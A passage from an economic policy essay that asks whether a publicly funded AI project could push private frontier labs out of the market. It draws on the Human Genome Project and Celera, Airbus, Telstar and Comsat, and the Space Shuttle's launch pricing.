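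Government customers would matter most to labs outside the project's own countries. France's armed forces ministry signed an agreement with Mistral at the end of 2025, and Albania's government invested $10 million in Thinking Machines, whose founder was born in Albania. If an American-led public project took the lead, other governments might spend more on their own suppliers to avoid depending on it. A European project would hurt Mistral more, because it could offer French ministries the same independence and perhaps a better price.

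Investors also react to one another. CNA's *Anthropic points to AI dangers, soaring sales in IPO filing* (2026) raised the possibility that a poor reception for Anthropic's shares would dampen enthusiasm for AI in general, and Toma expected venture investors to then grow more cautious. A government that announced a credible budget of several hundred billion dollars might therefore frighten investors years before its project led in anything. Labs that need to raise money soon would be most at risk, while Anthropic has enough cash to wait and see whether the government follows through.

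Google and Meta wouldn't need to persuade investors. Meta might still stop building its own frontier models if it trusted the public supplier, because it earns its money from advertising and Zuckerberg has defended its open models partly as a way to avoid depending on a competitor's technology. A public model sold to everyone on equal terms would meet much of that need. Google would lose more business by stopping, because it sells its models to other companies as well as using them in its own products.

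## Past cases of public entrants facing private firms

No public project has led in AI, but governments have competed with private companies in other technologies, with very different results. Free data from the Human Genome Project destroyed most of the market for a private company's database. Airbus took roughly half the airliner market with help from European governments, but its main rival is still in business. A law kept AT&T from running America's international satellite business. NASA's low prices helped keep private American rockets out of the launch market until the government changed its policy.

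### The race for the human genome

The Human Genome Project was a public and charitable effort to read the full sequence of human DNA, about three billion chemical letters (base pairs). It ran from 1990 to 2003, with laboratories in six countries. The US National Institutes of Health and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, paid for 90 percent of the human sequencing, according to *The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018).

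Here the private company was the entrant. In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter and a maker of sequencing machines announced a new firm, later named Celera Genomics, that would sequence the human genome much more cheaply. Celera aimed to finish in 2001, while the public project was due to finish in 2005. It would break the whole genome into fragments, read them with new machines that could run around the clock, and use computers to piece them together from their overlaps. This would skip the slow work of mapping the DNA first.

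Celera planned to make money from subscriptions. Venter (2000), in *Prepared Statement of J. Craig Venter, Ph.D*, compared the business to Bloomberg and Lexis-Nexis, which sell organised information and the tools to search it. Celera promised to give researchers the basic human sequence free once it was complete. Customers would pay for the software and for notes on what each gene does. By April 2000, five large drug companies had subscribed.

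At first the public project looked likely to close. Maxson Jones and colleagues describe open calls to end its federal funding, and a congressional hearing in June 1998 on whether Celera had made it redundant. Venter had already suggested that the public scientists sequence the mouse instead. Francis Collins, who led the American side of the project, replied that nothing bound Celera to its promise to release data every three months, since its managers or shareholders could change their minds. The committee agreed that both efforts should continue. A public AI project might face the same question whenever a private lab offered to do its work for less. A good answer would be that the public project guarantees access, which a company can't easily do.

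The public project then sped up. The Wellcome Trust increased its funding, and in 1999 the project concentrated its sequencing in five centres. It bought the same machines as Celera. It also brought its finishing date forward to 2003 and planned to produce a rough draft first, by 2001.

Which project was ahead depended on the measure. In January 2000, Celera's own fragments covered 81 percent of the genome, or 90 percent when combined with the public data. In March, the Sanger Centre's *Genome talks collapse over commercial ownership* (2000) reported that the public project had produced more than twice as many bases as Celera. In April, Venter told Congress that the public project had only about two-thirds of the coverage Celera had reached in January, and that its data were an unordered collection of more than 500,000 fragments. These claims don't necessarily conflict, because reading the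 same stretch of DNA repeatedly adds bases without adding coverage.

The public Human Genome Project, led by Francis Collins, and Craig Venter's company, Celera, had discussed working together, but the talks collapsed in March 2000. On 26 June, Collins and Venter announced the first survey of the human genome together at the White House with President Clinton. Ari Patrinos, a US Department of Energy official, had negotiated their agreement to declare a tie. The two teams published their drafts a day apart in February 2001. Neither had a large enough lead in capability to make the other give up.

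### How free data took away Celera's product

The public project's policy was to put new sequences online within 24 hours, but in 1997 some centres released data only every three months. Once the data were online, anyone could use them without paying or asking permission.

Celera never kept its promise to release data quarterly. Progress Educational Trust's *Celera to stop charging for genome data* reports that academics could download up to one million base pairs a week for free, while companies had to pay. At that rate, an academic would have needed about 56 years to download one human genome.

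Pollack (2005) reported in the *New York Times* article *Celera to Quit Selling Genome Information* that Celera had about 25 companies and 200 academic institutions as subscribers at its peak. An individual academic paid thousands of dollars, and a big drug company paid millions a year. Celera's revenue reached $121 million in the year to June 2002 but had fallen to about $30 million three years later, mainly because subscriptions had expired.

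Well before that, in 2002, Celera ousted Venter and turned to developing drugs. That June it cut 132 jobs, or 16 percent of its workforce, mostly in sequencing, data management, sales and administration (LabMedica's *Celera to Focus on Drug Discovery* (2002)). In April 2005 it announced that it would stop selling the database and give 30 billion base pairs of human, mouse and rat data to a public one.

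According to Pollack, the business faltered because the public project was offering much the same information free. Collins told Agres in *Dueling Databases* that he would be surprised to see any company plan a business around subscriptions to such basic data again.

The public project could remove Celera's exclusive product without being first. In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, Williams studied genes that Celera had sequenced before the public project did. Celera could restrict the use of its data on a gene for up to two years, but it lost that control once the public project had sequenced the same gene.

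The public project's free release of its data probably hurt Celera more than a long lead with paid access would have. If the public project had finished two years early and charged drug companies $5 million a year for access, Celera could have arrived later, charged $3 million for similar data and still had a business. Because the public data was free, Celera could charge only for what it added.

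Celera's revenue kept growing for two years after the free draft appeared. Some customers evidently valued the software and notes it added, though others may simply have been tied to long contracts. Celera also had reasons besides free data to leave the information business. It had begun expanding into drug discovery before its revenue peaked, and its managers may have thought drugs would earn more than data. It could afford the move because investors had put a billion dollars into the information business, according to Start Up's *At Celera, the Swagger is Gone*. But a database with good prospects would have been worth keeping alongside the drugs, so free data were probably the main reason Celera gave it up.

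The free release of the public data also helped Celera during the race. The data raised Celera's coverage of the genome from 81 to 90 percent in January 2000, and its final version also relied on them.

A human genome sequence hardly goes out of date, so once a good free copy exists, a seller can't bring out a much better one each year. A free AI model competes with the best private models only until the labs release better ones, which is why free models have pushed weaker labs out of frontier training and left stronger ones in place. To have the effect that free data had on Celera, a public project would have to give away a leading model in every generation.

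### Customers who paid for free data

The public project had allies among Celera's potential customers. *The commercial roots of the genomic commons* (Sturdy, 2025) describes how large drug companies began funding DNA data that anyone could use for free several years before Celera existed. Small biotechnology firms were then applying for patents on tens of thousands of gene fragments, and drug companies feared they would need permission from many owners to develop a single product.

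Some drug companies bought access to private data, as SmithKline Beecham did in 1993 with a $125 million deal for exclusive use of one firm's gene fragments. Merck instead put an initial $10 million into a project, begun in 1994 at Washington University and elsewhere, that published similar fragments for anyone to use. The academic researchers it funded were soon producing them about as fast as the private firms. Later, thirteen drug and technology companies joined public and charitable funders to publish common genetic variations between people. By 2005, even the most confident private sellers of such data had conceded that they might as well release theirs.

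Sturdy argues that the drug companies did this to protect their own position. Their profits came from drugs, so they lost nothing if the data were free, and free data kept smaller firms from gaining power over them. Large companies that use AI but don't sell it have a similar interest. A bank that spends heavily on AI might help pay for a free public model just to avoid depending on two or three labs. But training a frontier model would be a large expense for almost any bank, whereas Merck's $10 million was a small one for a drug company.

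### What Celera did to the public project

Dennis Gilbert, chief scientific officer of Celera's sister company Applied Biosystems, told Pollack that competition from Celera had accelerated the public project. Donald Kennedy, the editor of *Science*, agreed, saying there was "no doubt" that the world was getting the genome well before it would have without Venter (California Healthline's *Human Genome Rivalry Stirs Among Public, Private Teams*).

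The public Human Genome Project moved its finish date forward by two years after Celera's announcement, which suggests that Celera's challenge sped it up. Part of that gain came from new sequencing machines, which the project might have bought anyway. But the extra money, the smaller number of centres and the decision to produce a rough draft first all followed Celera's challenge.

The Human Genome Project reordered its work because a private company, Celera, threatened to finish first. Celera's president, Craig Venter, warned Congress in April 2000 that the public project might be sacrificing quality for credit. As a rival he had reason to say so, and the project did produce a more complete sequence by 2003. But it had to show Congress that it was worth funding, and a public AI project would be under the same pressure if a private lab were close behind. This is awkward for anyone who wants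 a public AI project so that it can take its time over safety.

Celera's parent company also had an unusual reason to enter the race. It owned Applied Biosystems, which made the sequencing machines both sides used, so it would sell more machines whichever side won. Nvidia similarly profits when the labs it invests in buy its chips.

Investors in other biotechnology companies were alarmed for a different reason. On 14 March 2000, Clinton and the British prime minister, Tony Blair, issued a joint statement in favour of releasing raw genome data quickly. The statement only restated the public project's policy, but Clinton's press secretary misunderstood it, and investors reacted as if the two leaders had condemned all patents on human genes. Venter told Congress that biotechnology shares fell more than 17 percent in two days and lost over $50 billion in value. Technology shares had peaked four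 days before the statement, so the statement can't explain all of the long decline that followed.

Most genomics firms survived the fall in share prices. *The emergence of commercial genomics* traces 470 of them between 1990 and 2004. The number with publicly traded shares kept rising until it reached 88 in 2002, then levelled off. By 2004, 5 percent of the 470 firms had dissolved and 25 percent had become part of other companies. As with the fall in Nvidia's shares after DeepSeek's release, the sudden drop in share prices was a poor guide to how many companies would leave the industry.

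Celera stayed open during these years, but its second business also struggled. At the start of 2006 it took full ownership of a company that developed diagnostic tests, and it planned to find partners or buyers for its main drug programmes (analytica-world's *Celera Genomics Acquires Full Ownership of Celera Diagnostics Joint Venture*). A lab that left frontier training to specialise might find the new field just as hard.

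### Airbus and the American airliner makers

A group of European governments set up Airbus in 1970 to compete with the American companies that dominated the airliner market. The governments supported it for decades, mainly through launch aid, meaning cheap or interest-free loans for developing new aircraft. The Lexington Institute's *European Aircraft Subsidies*, which argues against the loans, says American companies once controlled 85 percent of the market.

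Airbus gained market share slowly. By the early 1990s it had 30 to 35 percent of the market for large airliners, while Boeing had more than half and McDonnell Douglas had 10 to 15 percent. According to Lexington, Boeing later lost its majority of new orders and deliveries.

Airbus won orders without a clear overall lead in capability. Its first airliner, the A300, was the first wide-body jet with only two engines, which made it economical on busy routes of moderate length. Boeing had better aircraft for other routes. Airlines choose aircraft by range, seats, fuel use and price, so a new maker can compete without having the best aircraft for every purpose.

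Two of the three American makers stopped building airliners, but Airbus was not the only cause. Lockheed announced in 1981 that it would end production of the TriStar, its only jet airliner. The TriStar and McDonnell Douglas's DC-10 were very similar, and American airlines had divided their orders between them, so neither sold enough to recover its development costs. Airbus may have taken some further sales from both. Lockheed's shares reportedly rose on the news, perhaps because shareholders thought it had stayed too long.

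McDonnell Douglas merged with Boeing in 1997. ITIF's *Lina Khan's Defective Critique of Boeing as National Champion* (2024) argues that the merger was about defence and barely changed the airliner market, because McDonnell Douglas already depended almost entirely on military work. The US Department of Defense supported the deal. If ITIF is right, McDonnell Douglas had lost most of its airline customers before the merger, while Airbus was growing. How far Airbus caused that loss remains unclear.

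Aircraft makers also have a particular reason to fear losing share. Workers get faster with each aircraft they build, which lowers the cost of the next one. A maker that loses orders therefore cuts its costs more slowly and finds the next order harder to win. Airbus could weaken a trailing rival this way without having a better product. *Dynamic efficiencies of the 1997 Boeing‐McDonnell Douglas merger*, by An and Zhao, examines whether the merger sped up workers' learning.

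Boeing stayed in the market. Macmillan's textbook chapter *High-Technology Export Subsidies* uses a simple game to illustrate why a subsidy may fail to remove a rival. Without help, Airbus would drop out and Boeing would produce alone. With a $25 subsidy, Airbus produces regardless of what Boeing does. But Boeing still makes money with a competitor in the market, so it produces too. Airbus ends up with $20, less than the $25 Europe spent. The subsidy would be more likely to pay off if it made Boeing leave.

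Under the quitting rule, Boeing stayed because the value of second place covered its costs. The subsidy paid for Airbus's entry but didn't reduce Boeing's income enough to make it quit. As in the earlier example with three followers, Boeing also had more reason to stay after the other private firms left.

The United States and Europe argued for decades about whether the support was fair. American officials said that launch aid broke trade rules, and Europeans replied that Boeing benefited from military contracts, public research and tax breaks. The Lexington Institute's *Study* predicted that the World Trade Organization would find that some of the European subsidies violated trade treaties. The WTO did, and it later ruled against some of the American support for Boeing too.

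In 1992 the United States and the European Community agreed to limit aircraft subsidies, and both Airbus and Boeing seem to have charged more afterwards. If so, European subsidies to Airbus had reduced what Boeing could earn on each aircraft, though not by enough to drive it out of the market.

Boeing also had government support, so it is not a clean example of a private follower surviving a public competitor. A frontier lab might get similar help. If a European project began taking customers from American labs, the US government could give those labs more contracts, raise tariffs on the European service, or do both.

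### Communications satellites after Telstar

In July 1962, NASA launched Telstar, a communications satellite that AT&T had designed, built and paid for. It soon relayed live television across the Atlantic. AT&T was by far the largest telephone company in the United States and the only one that carried international calls. If private companies had been free to develop satellite communications, AT&T would have started with the most money, many of the likely customers and a working satellite.

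About seven weeks after Telstar's launch, President Kennedy signed the Communications Satellite Act, which gave America's part in international satellite communications to a new corporation, Comsat. The article *Telstar* quotes NASA as saying that the law arose from a fear that commercial satellites would in practice be AT&T's. AT&T could take part in Comsat but couldn't have a monopoly.

Comsat was only partly public. Some members of Congress wanted the government to own the satellites, while Senator Robert Kerr and an alliance of communications companies wanted private ownership. The Museum of Broadcast Communications' *Communications Satellite Corporation* describes the compromise as a "government corporation" that would operate like a private business but serve the public interest. Comsat then helped found Intelsat, an international consortium that ran a worldwide network for its members.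 Intelsat's first satellite, Early Bird, was launched in 1965 (IEEE-USA InSight).

Congress forced AT&T out with a law it passed before any satellite had paying customers to compete for. Kennedy had called for federal involvement in July 1961, a year before Telstar flew, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission. MacAskill models his AI project on Intelsat, and the history suits his plan, which also relies on a ban.

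Competition played a larger part on the technical side. NASA had hired two of AT&T's rivals to try other designs. RCA built Relay, which flew in a medium orbit like Telstar. Hughes Aircraft built Syncom for a much higher orbit, about 20,000 miles up, where a satellite circles the Earth once a day. By 1964, two Telstars, two Relays and two Syncoms had worked in space.

Satellites like Telstar moved across the sky and soon passed out of range, so continuous service would have needed dozens of them, with ground stations to follow each one. The space historian Joseph Pelton told SpaceNews that three satellites in the higher orbit could cover the globe at much lower cost. They also need fewer ground stations because they stay in a fixed position in the sky. Early Bird used this orbit, although it was harder to reach.

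AT&T therefore led in July 1962 with a design that others soon improved on. The government had helped bring this about by funding several approaches at once, before anyone knew which would work best. A public AI project with a limited budget could do the same, much as EFAI may do with new architectures. Still, AT&T presumably had the money and engineers to adopt the better orbit too, but the law removed it from the business before it had the chance.

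### The Space Shuttle's prices

The Space Shuttle, NASA's reusable spacecraft, first flew in 1981. In July 1982, President Reagan made it the country's primary launch system. NASA had promoted it as cheaper than any existing or future conventional rocket (MIT OpenCourseWare).

The Space Shuttle turned out to be very expensive. L5 News (1985), a magazine for supporters of space settlement, calculated from NASA's own projections that a launch in the fiscal years 1986 to 1988 would cost about $250 million on average. Customers paid far less, and GAO, which audits federal spending for Congress, found that NASA was subsidising other users. In 1977 NASA had set a fixed price of $18 million a launch for commercial and foreign customers, to last three years. Even after a decade of inflation, that price would have been a small fraction of the cost.

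In 1985 the US government was deciding what to charge for future space shuttle flights. A price covering only each flight's running costs would have been about $42 million in 1982 dollars, and would probably have ended the use of conventional American rockets. Adding a charge for the shuttle itself would have raised the price to about $76 million. Congressional Budget Office (1985) told a Senate subcommittee that a high price could encourage private American companies to enter the launch market, but would leave the shuttle underused and might help Arianespace, its main European competitor.

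The government's policies conflicted. In May 1983, Reagan announced full support for private companies that wanted to operate conventional rockets (White House's *Announcement of United States Government Support for Private Sector Commercial Operations* (1983)), but NASA kept offering subsidised launches to those companies' likely customers. A government that praised its private AI labs while selling a public model below cost would have a similar conflict.

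Accounts differ on how much the subsidies mattered. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, named investors' fear of being undercut by the government as a major obstacle to private launches in *Private Launchers Can Ease America's Space Vehicle Crisis*. In a later paper, *America's Space Policy*, it accused NASA of using the subsidies deliberately to keep companies out. Both papers argued for a change of policy.

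*Viewpoint* in Reason, a libertarian magazine critical of NASA's monopoly, disagreed in part. Several entrepreneurs had designed new reusable vehicles but couldn't raise the money to build them. Some makers of conventional rockets blamed NASA's prices for similar trouble. After comparing prices, the magazine concluded that NASA's policy was not the reason the new designs went unbuilt. Investors may have doubted that the vehicles would work. Low prices were a more direct threat to companies that wanted to sell launches on proven rockets, since these companies could have competed for the shuttle's customers immediately.

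On 28 January 1986, the shuttle Challenger broke apart after launch, killing its crew of seven. NASA grounded the remaining shuttles, and a backlog of satellites awaiting launch began to build. In August, Reagan decided to reserve the shuttle mainly for military, scientific and space station missions, leaving commercial satellites to conventional rockets (Resources' *Space Transportation Policy*).

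Private companies couldn't respond immediately because a new conventional rocket took 24 to 36 months to produce. Government orders helped them restart. *Setting Space Transportation Policy for the 1990s* (1986) reports that the government raised its order for large Titan IV rockets from 10 to 23 and approved a new medium-sized rocket to launch four satellites a year from 1989. American companies began launching commercial satellites that year.

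The companies could return because they still had their designs and a government customer. Labs that had stopped frontier training might come back about as quickly if they had kept their researchers and could get chips, and much more slowly otherwise.

The shuttle accident also exposed the danger of relying on one public supplier. The shuttle's prices had held back American companies, but Arianespace, the main foreign rival, had kept competing throughout. If a public AI project displaced the private labs and then had to shut down because of a security breach, its users would have few domestic alternatives and might turn to foreign ones.

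### Comparing the four cases

| Case | Capability lead | Market share | Exit | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human Genome Project and Celera, 1998–2005 | None that lasted, and the two announced their drafts together | Celera's revenue fell by about three quarters in three years | Celera stopped selling its database but survived as a company | A free public version of nearly the same data |
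| Airbus, from 1970 | No clear overall lead | From nothing to roughly half of airliner sales | Lockheed and McDonnell Douglas left, and Boeing stayed | Subsidised competition in a crowded market |
| Telstar and Comsat, 1962–1965 | AT&T at first, then satellites in a higher orbit | Comsat received the American share by law | AT&T lost the chance to run the international business | Statute |
| Space Shuttle, 1982–1986 | No evident advantage for ordinary commercial satellites | Subsidised launches competed with private American ones and Arianespace | Most private American launchers stayed out, then entered after the policy changed | Low prices and government policy |

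Of these cases, Celera comes closest to a private firm leaving a market because a public rival outcompeted it. It was still free to sell its data, but stopped because too few people would pay. Airbus probably contributed to two exits, but over more than twenty years and alongside other causes. The other two cases depended heavily on government decisions about who was allowed to do what, so they can't show that a public project would succeed without such decisions.

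These four cases are a small sample, and they are the ones people remember. Historians seldom write about public entrants that won no customers and closed, so the sample probably makes public entry look more powerful than it usually is. In the genome race, the public project also started first and the company had to catch up, which is the reverse of what advocates of a public AI project have in mind.

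Celera was also small, having raised about a billion dollars, while Anthropic had $131 billion available after its share offering. A lab with that much money can wait much longer than Celera could to see whether a public competitor keeps its funding.

AI differs most from these earlier cases in its pace of improvement. Airlines fly the same type of aircraft for decades, and the human genome needed only one good reference sequence, but the top AI model has usually been overtaken within a few months. A private lab that loses its customers to a public model may therefore get a chance to win them back within months, which neither Celera nor Lockheed had. To take that chance, however, the lab must pay for another round of frontier training, and it could have to do so repeatedly if the public project kept releasing better models.
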